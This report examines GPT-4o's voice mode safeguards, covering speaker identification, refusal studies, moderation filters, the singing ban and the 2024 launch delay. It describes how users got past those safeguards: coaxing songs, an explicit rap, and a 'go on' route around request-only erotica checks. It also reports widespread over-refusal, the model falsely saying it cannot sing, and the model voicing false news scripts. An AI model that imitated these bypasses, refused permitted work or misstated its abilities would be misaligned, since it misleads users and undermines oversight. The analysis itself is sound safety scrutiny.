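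GPT-4o could identify some well-known people by voice, and its refusals hid this ability. Private individuals are probably safer than OpenAI's emphasis on them suggests, because a model is very unlikely to name a speaker whose voice it has never encountered with a name attached. The greater dangers for them are that the model gives a wrong name or compares their voice with a recording the user already has. When a recording of a public figure is obscure, the model can identify the speaker, but there is a serious reason for it not to.

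The trait score is less informative because it combines two opposite behaviours, refusing and giving a hedged answer. Suppose half the requests called for each. GPT-4o would score 0.84 if it refused every ungrounded request but mishandled 32% of the permitted questions, which would annoy people who asked about accents. It would score the same if it handled every permitted question well but made unfounded claims in response to 32% of the ungrounded requests, regularly speculating about strangers' religion or criminal history. The 24-point gain could also have come mostly from either behaviour.

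The score may also include milder errors, such as naming an accent without hedging. OpenAI doesn't say whether a hedged but wrong answer counted as correct. If it did, a model could score well even if it mistook Australian accents for British ones.

OpenAI's published recording of the early model attributing a trait to a speaker doesn't clarify the rule either. The company labels it a "jailbreak", meaning the tester got around the model's safeguards, but the final rule allows GPT-4o to discuss such traits if it hedges. The early model may have answered too bluntly, or OpenAI's rule may have been stricter at the time.

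### The National Taiwan University study

In February 2025, Lin and colleagues at National Taiwan University published a broad independent test of GPT-4o's audio understanding that also recorded when the model refused. They tested the October 2024 audio model through the API. On some tasks GPT-4o got almost nothing right, although weaker models did well. When they read its replies, they found that it had apologised and declined to answer.

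Most of the evidence comes from Dynamic-SUPERB, a collection of 180 tasks on speech, music and other sounds, contributed by researchers around the world. Lin and colleagues also used MMAU, which has 10,000 multiple-choice questions that require expert knowledge or reasoning. They took another 400 questions from CMM, which tests whether a model claims to hear sounds that aren't there.

The researchers counted refusals in two ways. A simple program searched each reply for words such as "sorry" and "apologize", and a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, classified each reply as a refusal or not. The researchers read samples and found that both methods made mistakes, so any refusal rate for a voice model depends partly on how refusals are counted. The language model classified some correct transcriptions as refusals, and the word search missed cases in which GPT-4o was supposed to sing but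 recited the lyrics instead.

GPT-4o refused nearly every request to classify a speaker's age or gender. Lin and colleagues described both as ungrounded inferences, but of the two, OpenAI's list mentions only gender identity. If age counts as a sensitive trait instead, GPT-4o should have given a hedged estimate under OpenAI's standard, so it over-refused requests about age.

GPT-4o was inconsistent in refusing speaker verification, so its refusals offer weak privacy protection. Dynamic-SUPERB contains two sets of questions that ask whether the same person is speaking in different clips, and GPT-4o tended to refuse one set and answer the other. The researchers suspected that this was due to differences in the wording of the instructions or the quality of the audio.

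GPT-4o needlessly refused to count speakers, possibly because its safeguards also affected this related task. But Lin and colleagues found that it also refused many requests with no plausible connection to privacy, such as identifying a chord or marking the beats in a piece of music. They suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to decline when it was likely to be wrong.

Some of GPT-4o's refusals to answer questions about people may reflect uncertainty as well as concern for privacy. Two tasks that asked how far a speaker was from the microphone support this explanation. GPT-4o responded only about 10% of the time when it had to choose from a list of answers. When it could answer freely, it refused much less often and gave estimates such as "approximately 1.5 to 2 meters".

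GPT-4o almost always declined to say whether a recording was a deepfake, which could even leave people less safe. Its accuracy on three deepfake detection tasks was 1.57%, 0% and 0%. OpenAI had not listed deepfake detection as a risk, and someone who receives a suspicious call might reasonably ask the model for help. However, it might have given bad advice if it had answered, since the other models Lin and colleagues compared did worse than random guessing.

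GPT-4o's refusals were concentrated in particular tasks, several of which asked about the speaker. It rarely refused on MMAU or CMM. The word search found refusals on 0.76% of MMAU questions, and the language model found them on 1.38%. On CMM, both methods found four refusals, or 1%. GPT-4o answered 60.5% of the main MMAU test correctly, more than any other model in the comparison. On CMM, it recognised that a sound was absent 83.75% of the time, compared with 59% for the next best model.

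Lin and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with other models, so they did not try to get around the refusals. Their results therefore describe how GPT-4o responded to plain requests and do not establish what it was able to do.

### The same model, asked again

Later researchers often found GPT-4o more willing to talk about people. Wang and colleagues asked its audio version about eight traits and used a smaller OpenAI model to judge the answers. The table shows how its refusals compare with OpenAI's categories and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

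| Trait | Place in OpenAI's scheme | GPT-4o refused | GPT-4o answered correctly | Gemini refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Not named, but close to appearance | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Income | Ungrounded | 94% | Under 0.1% | 46% |
| Education | Not named | 65% | 21% | 29% |
| Gender | Gender identity is ungrounded | 63% | 4% | 1% |
| Accent | Sensitive trait, so answer with a hedge | 54% | 6% | 1% |
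| Social stratum | Ungrounded | 49% | 15% | 5% |
| Age | Not named | 26% | 3% | 0% |
| Health | Not named | 20% | 35% | 1% |

Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4o had by far the strongest safeguards of the 13 models. But it did not follow OpenAI's rules closely. It refused more than half of the questions about accent, which it should have answered, and only about half of those about social stratum, which it should have refused.

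The refusal figures are probably too low. For gender, 32% of the replies were neither refusals nor correct answers. If those had been real guesses between male and female, many would have been right, given how well other models did. More likely, GPT-4o often avoided the question in ways the judging model did not count as refusals.

*SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on recordings in Southeast Asian languages. GPT-4o refused 89.5% of the questions about whether two clips came from the same speaker and answered the others correctly. Liao and colleagues interpret this as deliberate abstention by a model that understood the task. That is plausible, but GPT-4o may have answered only the easy comparisons, so these results don't show that it would have been right on the questions it refused.

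In the same tests, GPT-4o must have answered many questions about gender and age. It scored 59.4 out of 100 for gender, which it could not have reached if it had refused nearly every question. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92.5. Both models scored about 37 for sorting speakers into teenagers, adults and older people, not much better than guessing.

*Hearing Health in Home Healthcare* (2025) examined whether audio models could detect signs of illness in patients' voices, beginning with simpler traits. GPT-4o's audio model identified gender with 86% accuracy, and its age categories largely matched the patients' real ages. These results also contrast with those of Lin and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o almost always refused both questions. The studies differ in wording, recordings and possibly model version, so it is impossible to say which of these led GPT-4o to answer more often.

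Stewart and colleagues used the same model and prompt wording on two sets of recordings and found very different refusal rates. On six-second clips of 28 children aged 5 to 10 reading scripted speech, GPT-4o's audio model refused to estimate the child's age in 81% of attempts, to say whether the child was over 13 in 94%, and to say whether the child was over 18 in 96%. It almost never refused on classroom recordings of older children, but on six-second clips from the classroom, 42.5% of its answers wrongly put the child over 13.

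OpenAI retired this model in May 2026, and Stewart and colleagues then tested its successor, gpt-audio, on the younger group. It refused in all 924 attempts to say whether the child was over 13, and did the same when asked whether the child was over 18. When asked to estimate the child's age, it sometimes offered to help but requested the clip they had already sent. They could not confirm that the audio had reached the model, so the apparently strict privacy protection may have been a technical fault.

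An app that uses such a model to protect children would have to decide how to treat speakers whose age the model declines to judge. It would have protected all the children in this group if it treated these speakers as children, and none if it treated them as adults. A rule that shields people from intrusive guesses can therefore deprive children of safeguards unless the developer estimates age in some other way.

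### Newer models that guess from the words

More recent voice models may infer a trait from a speaker's words even when the trait is audible in their voice. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tested live voice systems, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, on recordings whose scripts conflicted with the speaker's voice. Three of the four systems in the accent test mostly named the country described in the script and cited acoustic features that weren't in the recording as evidence. GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent in at most one of 15 runs for each speaker.

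Age estimates were no better. Over 40 runs with four adult speakers, GPT Realtime 2 never gave an adult age, and its median estimates for the recordings were between 4.5 and 5.5 years. Google's Gemini Live gave an adult age in 19 of 40 runs. It did best on age but mostly inferred accents from the script, so inferring one trait from a voice did not mean a model could infer others.

*Voice or Stereotype?* found the same weakness with gender. When people's words went against a gender stereotype, a speech-to-speech model judged their gender by the topic and was wrong about most of them, in all three languages studied. The study recommends testing several remedies, including letting models refuse or express uncertainty and discouraging them from inferring gender unless asked.

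These findings undermine OpenAI's rule for sensitive traits. OpenAI allows an answer about an accent because the sound could support it, but a model that infers the accent from the script is making an ungrounded inference that appears grounded. Prefacing the answer with "based on the audio" makes this worse by misleading the user about where the answer came from. OpenAI could test for this by having people with different accents read the same script, then having each person read several different scripts.

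Models may also default to one answer. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tested models from the Gemini, Qwen, Phi and Gemma families and found that most of their age guesses fell in a narrow range. On 120 recordings of people aged 50 or over, no model guessed the speaker's age to within five years more than 3.3% of the time. Phi did not correctly identify the gender of any of the men.

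These models also have trouble recognising individuals, though further training may change that. In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that audio models had limited ability to compare speakers without special training. Modest extra training improved them substantially, though they still trailed conventional speaker-recognition systems. A developer who relies on a model's inability to recognise people would therefore need to retest the model after each round of training.

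OpenAI tested for these risks again in GPT-Live. Testers covered identifying speakers and inferring sensitive traits, as well as voices that sound like children's. They tested the models without ChatGPT's safeguards, which was the right choice for risks that OpenAI had addressed only through training in GPT-4o.

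## Disallowed speech, erotic and violent speech, and music

OpenAI relied on training alone to protect speakers' privacy, but it used both training and filters to control what GPT-4o said aloud. Most of the filters checked only transcripts.

OpenAI's rules disallow some content, such as instructions for a crime, in any form, including speech. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because such material may be "more evocative or harmful" when people hear it than when they read it. It restricted copyrighted audio, such as hit songs, because someone else owns it, even though it may be harmless to hear.

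### Carrying refusals from text to speech

GPT-4o had learned to refuse harmful written requests. Text-to-audio transfer is the extent to which it also refuses such requests when both the user and the model speak.

OpenAI measured transfer with its written safety tests, read aloud by software, and graded transcripts of the answers with its usual text classifier. One score is the share of answers that were not unsafe, and the other is the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. OpenAI published two conflicting sets of results:

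| Score | Where it appears | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe output | Main table of the PDF | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Avoiding unsafe output | Web page and the PDF's appendix | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Avoiding over-refusal | Main table of the PDF | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Avoiding over-refusal | Web page and the PDF's appendix | 0.89 | 0.91 |

OpenAI concluded that transfer was strong. Both sets support this, since text and audio scores never differ by more than two points. But the rate of unsafe answers is at least 13 times higher in one set than in the other. A score of 0.93 means about seven unsafe answers in 100, while 1.0, allowing for rounding, means at most one in 200.

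The conflict appears to have no published explanation. The lower scores were still in the main table when OpenAI reposted the PDF in October 2024. A more cautious version of the model can't explain them, because it would have scored higher on safety and lower on over-refusal, and the lower set is worse on both. A harder test or an earlier checkpoint would explain them better. OpenAI attached a footnote about needlessly disconnected conversations to the over-refusal scores in the PDF, but disconnections wouldn't explain why the text scores are lower too.

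In the appendix, OpenAI compares the voice model with the GPT-4o text model in use at the time, and gives separate safety scores for six severe categories:

| Category | Text model in use | Voice model, text | Voice model, audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Illegal sexual content | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Extremist propaganda | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
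| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The lowest audio score is for sexual content involving minors, where about two answers in 100 were unsafe. Any failure in this category is serious, so this is a poor result, although the text model already in use did worse. OpenAI did not publish the number of requests in each category, so a difference of one or two points may be due to chance.

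Misheard requests may slightly inflate both audio scores, because an irrelevant answer counts as safe if the request was harmful and passes as a non-refusal if it was harmless.

OpenAI claimed transfer only for refusals. It left open whether GPT-4o's good results on written medical exams would carry over to speech, for example.

By 2026, OpenAI was more careful about what such tests could establish. For GPT-Live, it again converted written requests to speech, but it also used recordings from users who had agreed to share them. It said real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories and include persistent attempts to overcome the model's refusals. It warned that good results on the synthetic requests "may not translate to production behavior", a caution that also applies to the 2024 scores.

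OpenAI used real recordings to build the test around cases that Advanced Voice Mode was still handling badly. The results therefore don't show how often it failed in normal use, but they confirm that users were still getting unsatisfactory answers two years after the launch. On sexual content, the smaller GPT-Live model scored 0.95 and its predecessor 0.97, but the difference was not statistically significant.

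### Following a request through the system

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT aloud for help forging a prescription. The system has several chances to stop the request:

1. Software transcribes the user's words, and OpenAI's moderation model, a classifier that looks for harmful text, reads the transcript. If it flags the request, the system blocks the reply.
2. GPT-4o receives the original sound and should refuse because of its training.
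3. If GPT-4o complies, software transcribes the reply and the moderation model checks that as well.
4. If the reply gets through, OpenAI may later detect the misuse and act against the user's account, but by then the user has heard the answer.

The voice output classifier also runs, but it checks only whose voice the model is using, so instructions for forgery spoken in an approved voice would pass.

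As with the voice classifier, OpenAI does not say whether users hear the start of a reply before the system blocks it. OpenAI also gives two different thresholds for blocking: output in "certain high-severity categories" in its summary of the safeguards, and any "potentially harmful language" in the fuller description. The system might therefore allow help with forging a prescription under the first threshold but block it under the second.

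For erotic and violent speech, OpenAI describes a check on the user's side of the conversation only. That check should work if the user openly asks for an erotic story. But the user could ask for a love story and say "go on" whenever the voice pauses. None of these requests is erotic, and OpenAI describes no check designed to stop the story if it becomes explicit. The moderation model still scans the replies for disallowed content, but ordinary erotica may not be severe enough for it to block.

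OpenAI may have had other protections that it didn't mention. OpenAI's *Model Card for GPT-4o*, a later version for a US government programme, gives the same description, but OpenAI based it on the original card, so the repetition is weak confirmation. Checking only the request lets the system finish the check before the model starts to speak, and avoids interrupting an adventure story because of a sword fight.

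The rule for requests is unclear too. OpenAI writes in one place that the system blocks the reply if the prompt "contains erotic or violent language", and in another that it looks for a request for such content. The difference matters to someone who describes an assault and asks where to get help, because they have used violent language without requesting it. OpenAI published no scores for this safeguard, so we don't know how often it missed erotic requests or blocked replies to people like this.

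### What a block sounds like

In *Losing the plot*, the blogger 0x4d44 describes using Advanced Voice Mode to practise Spanish with short stories. It usually worked well for about 45 minutes. After that, the conversation cut off more and more often, and a different voice said its guidelines didn't allow it to talk about the subject. The change of voice suggests that a filter outside the model had stopped the reply and played a standard message. It is unclear why this happened more often in long conversations.

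Others complained on OpenAI's forum. In *Frustration with Over-Censorship in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode*, one user reported that the model constantly brought up its guidelines in conversations about mundane subjects such as the design of AI systems. People who are happy with a product seldom post about it, so such complaints can't show how common the problem was.

OpenAI's scores can't establish a refusal rate for everyday use either. GPT-4o refused 9% or 18% of the harmless spoken requests in the test, depending on which set of scores is right. If it had refused even 9% of ordinary requests, someone making 20 of them would have had about an 85% chance of at least one refusal. The test probably contained many harmless requests that sound suspicious, which is a sensible way to look for over-refusal but tells us little about everyday use.

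GPT-Live has more ways to respond. Its safeguards check what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation. They can steer the reply in a safer direction, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support on the screen. They end the conversation only in higher-risk cases. This helps users who mention violence for an innocent reason, because a false alarm doesn't have to end the call.

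### What the transcript misses

A moderation model that reads transcripts can't detect a threatening tone, and it may miss sounds that aren't words, such as moans or screams. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new voice mode can bark like a dog and laugh* describes a clip from the limited alpha release in which the voice counts quickly, takes an audible breath after 30 and then sounds slightly winded. The user who posted the clip pointed out that the transcript didn't include the breath.

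OpenAI acknowledged this gap in a footnote that appears on the web page but not in the PDF. It wrote that the safeguards for erotic and violent speech "were not designed to include nonverbal vocalizations or other sound effects", such as an erotic moan, a violent scream or gunshots. It added that there is "some evidence" that GPT-4o refuses requests for sound effects more generally, but didn't describe the evidence.

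Early users found that the model produced sound effects fairly readily. In June 2024, OpenAI accidentally gave a few people access to the new voice. Willison (2024), in *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview*, pointed to a recording in which it told one of them a spooky story with thunder in the background. After the alpha began, Digital Trends reported on a story with ominous background sounds that surprised the user, and The Decoder found several clips of animal noises.

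These clips don't directly contradict OpenAI. The model might refuse a request for a gunshot and still add thunder to a ghost story unprompted, and none of the sounds was violent or erotic. But the clips show that a tendency to refuse requests is a weak substitute for a filter, because it can't stop sounds the model adds without being asked.

Transcripts can also be wrong. In its guide *ChatGPT Voice*, OpenAI warns that a transcript may not match what the user or ChatGPT said, especially if there is background noise or people talk over each other. In *Advanced Voice Mode Limited*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user who tested the API for live speech reports that the transcript sometimes had nothing to do with what they had said, and might contain a stray phrase such as "Thank you for watching". The model still responded correctly to what the user had actually said.

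If the moderation model receives the same faulty transcript that users see, a dangerous request could reach it as a harmless phrase, while GPT-4o responds to the original audio. We don't know whether it does, because OpenAI might transcribe speech for moderation with different software. Noise is a particular concern because it could make both layers of protection fail at once. It could spoil the transcript, and OpenAI had anecdotal evidence that it weakened GPT-4o's safeguards.

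### Music and the ban on singing

A text model can infringe copyright in a song by reproducing its lyrics. A speech model might also reproduce the tune or the sound of a particular recording. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could repeat material from its training data but did not publish the results.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material, adapted some of its text filters to spoken conversations, and built new filters to detect and block music in the model's output. For the alpha, it also instructed the model not to sing at all. Willison interpreted the ban as a way to stop GPT-4o from reproducing recordings in its training data. That is probably right, since OpenAI listed the ban among its copyright measures.

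A text filter can recognise lyrics but not a hummed melody. A music filter can detect a melody, although OpenAI doesn't say whether its filters covered unaccompanied singing or how accurate they were. The instruction not to sing covered all singing, including lullabies that are out of copyright, but a user might persuade the model to ignore it.

Users got around the ban almost immediately. On 30 July 2024, the day the alpha began, one user posted clips of the voice performing a short birthday rap and beatboxing, according to Digital Trends. Another had it try to sing as a frog, a cat and a dog, with mixed results. Within days, Weatherbed collected examples for The Verge in *Watch ChatGPT's new voice mode sing, mimic accents, and correct pronunciation*.

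OpenAI kept the restriction when it released the feature more widely that September. Beebom's *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode* reports that the model replied "I can't sing or hum" when the reviewer asked for a lullaby, and "I can't produce music" when asked for opera or a rhyme. Both answers were misleading, because OpenAI had demonstrated the model singing in May. The model could sing but had instructions not to.

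In the same period, AJ Smith, who leads an AI engineering team at S&P Global, recorded a duet with ChatGPT of the Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby". Ars Technica's *Man tricks OpenAI's voice bot into duet of The Beatles' Eleanor Rigby* (2024) describes the voice as a little quavery. ChatGPT seemed to reproduce the melody of the opening line but then improvised the rest while reciting the lyrics. Smith said he hadn't asked it to sing along. Ars Technica's staff also coaxed it into singing "Happy Birthday" with a perfect melody.

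Futurism reported that a user got the voice to perform an explicit rap song. The user said the performance included copyrighted lyrics, moaning and sound effects. If so, it got past the ban on singing and the copyright safeguards, and it included one of the sounds that OpenAI had said its filters weren't designed to catch.

A shaky duet does little direct harm, because nobody would listen to it instead of the record. The failures matter more as evidence about the safeguards. The lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby" would have been obvious in a transcript, and part of the melody was recognisable, yet neither the text filters nor the music filters stopped the performance. These examples don't show how often the filters worked, since people post songs that get through far more often than refusals.

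In Lin and colleagues' API tests, where ChatGPT's instructions did not apply, GPT-4o sometimes recited lyrics instead of singing them, so training may also have discouraged singing. OpenAI does not appear to have announced an end to the ban. As of November 2026, its guide to ChatGPT's voice feature did not mention singing.

### False claims spoken aloud

The moderation model flags harmful language, which a false news report may not contain. It might therefore miss the false claims and conspiracy theories that OpenAI's testers got GPT-4o to speak. The testers feared that an emotional voice would make these more convincing. OpenAI found that the voice was no more persuasive than a human, but this is only partly reassuring, because a propagandist might accept a slightly less persuasive voice that costs almost nothing and can run without breaks.

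The problem remained long after launch. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested three voice assistants for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. They wrote three prompts for each of 20 false claims about health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation. The first asked whether the claim was true, the second assumed it was, and the third asked for a script presenting it as fact, often in the style of a radio broadcast.

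ChatGPT repeated the falsehood in 13 of 60 tests and Google's Gemini Live in 14, but Amazon's Alexa+ never did. ChatGPT complied with about half of the 20 requests for a false script meant to mislead others, so at most four of its 13 failures came from the other 40 prompts, which were ordinary questions.

The results also varied by subject. ChatGPT repeated none of the false health claims, and when the researchers asked for a radio segment claiming that the hepatitis B vaccine was unsafe, it debunked the claim. It repeated foreign disinformation in 5 of 15 tests. For one political claim, it opened with "Good evening, listeners!" and reported that a leaked document showed France promoting more than 200 military officers, which the false story presented as preparation for war. OpenAI may have trained the model more thoroughly to handle medical falsehoods, or the model may have had more information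 about vaccines than about recent political rumours.

Amazon attributed Alexa+'s performance to its safeguards and to agreements with news organisations that supply it with information. Access to current reporting would help a model recognise a recent hoax. But Blachez and colleagues used only false claims, so their audit didn't test whether Alexa+ also refuses to read out true stories that sound unlikely.

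The audit took place in February 2026. According to Willison, ChatGPT's voice mode still used a model from the GPT-4o era until July of that year, so the audit covered the same generation of technology that OpenAI's testers had examined. The results confirm that the model would read false stories aloud in a polished broadcasting style, but Blachez and colleagues did not measure whether anyone believed the stories. Researchers could test the concern about emotive delivery by playing the same false report to two groups of listeners, in a flat voice for one group and an emotional voice for the other, and comparing how many people in each group believed it.

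## The launch delay and the staged release

On 25 June 2024, OpenAI postponed the start of the voice mode's alpha by a month. An alpha is an early release to a small group of users that lets a company find problems before everyone gets the product. OpenAI was still improving its safeguards for spoken content at the time. The postponement did not affect GPT-4o's text and image features, which had been available in ChatGPT since 13 May.

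In May, OpenAI promised subscribers to its $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan an alpha "in the coming weeks". It had not announced a date for the general release, so the delay did not push one back. OpenAI gave its first estimate in its June statement, which 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* prints in full. It expected all Plus subscribers to have the voice mode in the autumn.

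### From the first tests to the wider release

| Date in 2024 | Event | Limits on the new voice |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Outside testers start work on early checkpoints | Testers only |
| 13 May | OpenAI announces GPT-4o and releases text and image input with text output | Testers only |
| 19 May | OpenAI withdraws Sky, one of ChatGPT's existing voices | Testers only |
| 25 June | OpenAI postpones the alpha from late June to late July | Testers only |
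| Late June | Outside testing of the ChatGPT voice mode ends | A few customers get access by mistake |
| 30 July | The alpha begins | Invited Plus subscribers, on phones; four voices; no singing, video or screen sharing |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card | As in July |
| Second half of September | OpenAI releases the voice mode more widely | Still no singing |

OpenAI said in its 13 May announcement that more than 70 outside experts had tested GPT-4o, and it began "extended red team access" that day. It did not say how many of them had tested the voice. OpenAI has never dated the four phases of testing, but the figure of 70 helps to date them. The first two phases had only 40 testers between them, so the third had begun before the announcement, unless some of the 70 worked outside the campaign. The fourth, in which testers used the iPhone app, probably took place in the weeks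 just before the alpha was due.

The accidental release came at almost the same time as the postponement. Willison wrote about it on 28 June, three days after OpenAI's statement, and noted that OpenAI had confirmed the mistake to the website Tom's Guide. The voice mode evidently worked well enough to run on a customer's phone, but one user's recording of a ghost story couldn't show whether the mode was safe or whether OpenAI's servers could support many users.

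On 25 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the alpha would start the following week, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s highly anticipated Advanced Voice could arrive ‘next week’* (2024). The alpha began on 30 July, 11 weeks after OpenAI had promised it "in the coming weeks". iClarified's *OpenAI Starts Rolling Out 'Advanced Voice Mode' to ChatGPT Plus Users* (2024) reports that the chosen subscribers received an email and a message in the app. VentureBeat found it unclear how OpenAI had chosen them.

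These users got less than OpenAI had demonstrated in May. Bloomberg (2024) had predicted this after the postponement, giving the example of a user who wants spoken comments on their dancing. This would require video from the phone's camera, and OpenAI was preparing video on a separate schedule.

On the day the alpha began, OpenAI told the public that it had tested the voice "with 100+ external red teamers across 45 languages", as quoted in Al Bawaba's *OpenAI begins rolling out its voice mode for ChatGPT* (2024). In the system card, OpenAI says that the testers spoke 45 languages, which is a weaker claim than that the voice was tested in 45 languages, as a reader would naturally take the announcement to mean. The card came out nine days after the alpha began, so the first customers were using the voice mode before they could read how OpenAI had tested it. The card also came out too early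 to include much of what those customers discovered.

The alpha lasted at least six and a half weeks. On 14 September, OpenAI dealt with a fault that had locked out some alpha users (OpenAI, *Advanced Voice inaccessible to some alpha users*, 2024). The wider release followed before the end of the month, in line with OpenAI's autumn schedule.

Developers also had to wait for GPT-4o's audio. In May, OpenAI planned to give a small group of trusted partners access to it through the API "in the coming weeks", but outside testers were still working on the API 12 weeks later.

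### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI said it needed another month "to reach our bar to launch". It was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", improving the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to respond to millions of people in real time.

OpenAI had already listed these tasks on 13 May, when it said it had to finish work on infrastructure, usability and safety before it could release GPT-4o's other inputs and outputs. The simplest interpretation of the June statement is that this work took longer than planned. A new and serious problem could also have caused the delay, but nothing in the statement's wording suggests one.

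Some of the reasons also explain this delay better than others. A small alpha doesn't need capacity for millions of people, so OpenAI's infrastructure better explains why most subscribers had to wait until autumn than why a few couldn't start in June. Unreliable refusals are a problem even in a small alpha. "User experience" is too vague to assess, since it could mean anything from badly timed replies to a confusing interface.

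News reports did not always give the three reasons equal weight. Bloomberg mentioned both safety and capacity in its opening sentence. The South China Morning Post ran the same article as *OpenAI delays advanced voice feature for ChatGPT*, under a summary that mentioned only "safety issues". VentureBeat printed the whole statement but named the need to detect and refuse content as the reason. Someone who read only the summaries could easily conclude that OpenAI had stopped the launch because the voice mode was unsafe, which is more than the company said.

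### How far red teaming caused the delay

There are two good reasons to suspect that the red teaming and the launch delay were connected. First, testers were trying final candidates in the app until late June, when OpenAI had planned to give customers the app's new voice mode. That schedule would have left almost no time to fix anything the last testers found. Second, OpenAI used the testers' work to build safeguards and to design tests of them, so their findings probably influenced its judgment of whether the model refused reliably enough.

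OpenAI did not mention red teaming in the June statement or link the postponement to any finding in the system card. OpenAI employees were also testing the model, and the company had automated tests of refusals. Any of this testing could have shown that the model needed more work.

The testers' most striking discovery, the model's imitation of a user's voice, probably did not cause the delay. The phrase "detect and refuse certain content" fits requests for things like erotic stories or instructions for a crime, but it is an odd way to describe fixing a model that slips into the wrong voice. OpenAI had also said on 13 May that it had built new safety systems for voice output and would allow only preset voices, so it was already working on this risk six weeks before the postponement. It may have learned in June that those systems worked badly, but there is no public evidence of this.

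The evidence suggests that red teaming contributed to safety work that OpenAI had not finished by late June, and that this unfinished work was one of its reasons for delaying the launch. Nobody has shown that a particular finding caused the delay. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the dates of the four red-teaming phases and of the most serious findings.

OpenAI said on 25 June that it was still improving the model's refusals, and its outside testing of the voice mode ended at about the same time. If it changed the model or its filters in July, customers may have received a version that no outside tester had tried. By OpenAI's own dates, its red teamers had done nearly all of their work before the delay. Axios (2024) could give the impression that they were testing throughout it, because it reported during the launch of the alpha that OpenAI had been doing "additional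 testing", including work with more than 100 red teamers.

### The dispute over Sky

A month before the postponement, OpenAI had withdrawn Sky, one of the five voices it introduced with the older voice feature in 2023, after the actor Scarlett Johansson complained. The GPT-4o demonstration in May 2024 had reminded many viewers of *Her*, a 2013 film in which Johansson voices an AI assistant. Johansson said that Sky sounded like her and that she had already turned down an offer to voice ChatGPT.

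OpenAI and Johansson agree that she received an offer. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), Altman discussed the idea of a sixth voice with Johansson on 11 September 2023, and she declined a week later. Altman contacted her team again on 10 May 2024, three days before the announcement of GPT-4o. OpenAI paused the use of the Sky voice on 19 May.

OpenAI denies imitating Johansson. It says Sky's voice is the natural voice of another professional actress, whom it won't name for privacy reasons. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), Altman said OpenAI had cast the actress before approaching Johansson and had never intended a resemblance. OpenAI says it selected its actors in the spring and recorded them in June and July 2023, which supports this account of the casting. The dates aren't evidence of whether the voices sound alike, which was Johansson's complaint.

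Several facts count against the idea that this dispute delayed the voice mode:

- When OpenAI paused Sky, it still promised the alpha "in the coming weeks", and it left that promise in place when it updated its account on 22 May.
- Withdrawing Sky left four voices, and the alpha started with four.
- Willison noted that the voice in the accidental June release clearly wasn't the one that people had compared to Johansson's, so the new mode was already working without it.
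- OpenAI did not mention Sky in its June statement.

The dispute may have made OpenAI more cautious about the launch in general, but that is speculation. Sky does not appear to have returned, as OpenAI's guide to ChatGPT's voice feature did not list it among the available voices in autumn 2026.

### The rushed launch in May

OpenAI also faced accusations in 2024 that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests for the May launch, which gave customers text output only. The accusations were mainly about the tests for catastrophic risks under the Preparedness Framework. They did not concern the red teaming of the voice mode, which ran from March until about six weeks after the launch.

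The Washington Post published the first detailed account in July, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, the company had invited employees to a party to celebrate the launch.

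A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests took place in a single week and that the schedule had been "squeezed", but he said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o instead, which the team had already tested.

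A later, more critical account by Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, reported that the teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. According to their source, the safety teams pleaded with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, for more time, but she said the date could not move. OpenAI wanted to present GPT-4o on 13 May because Google's developer conference was the next day. The source said the testing was not entirely finished or verified by the launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe.

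OpenAI disputes much of this. It told the Post that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes determined its release dates. The two accounts differ slightly on how long the tests lasted. OpenAI accepts that the time was short, but whether it was long enough remains in dispute.

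One disagreement concerned a rating that could have blocked the launch. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness "medium", and its rules did not allow it to release a model rated "high". Kahn and colleagues report that after the launch, an OpenAI safety researcher found the model might deserve a "high" rating. OpenAI replied that the higher results came from a flaw in the method. Outsiders can't check this explanation without the discarded results. The separate "low" rating for persuasion by voice relied on a study that questioned participants again a week after they heard the model, so it could hardly have been completed in the same hurried week.

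The voice mode had nearly four months of outside testing, although the length of a campaign is a poor measure of how many hours people worked. Headlines could easily mislead readers about this. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, for example, does not specify which tests it means, and someone who had just read about the postponed voice mode might assume that OpenAI had spent a week testing it.

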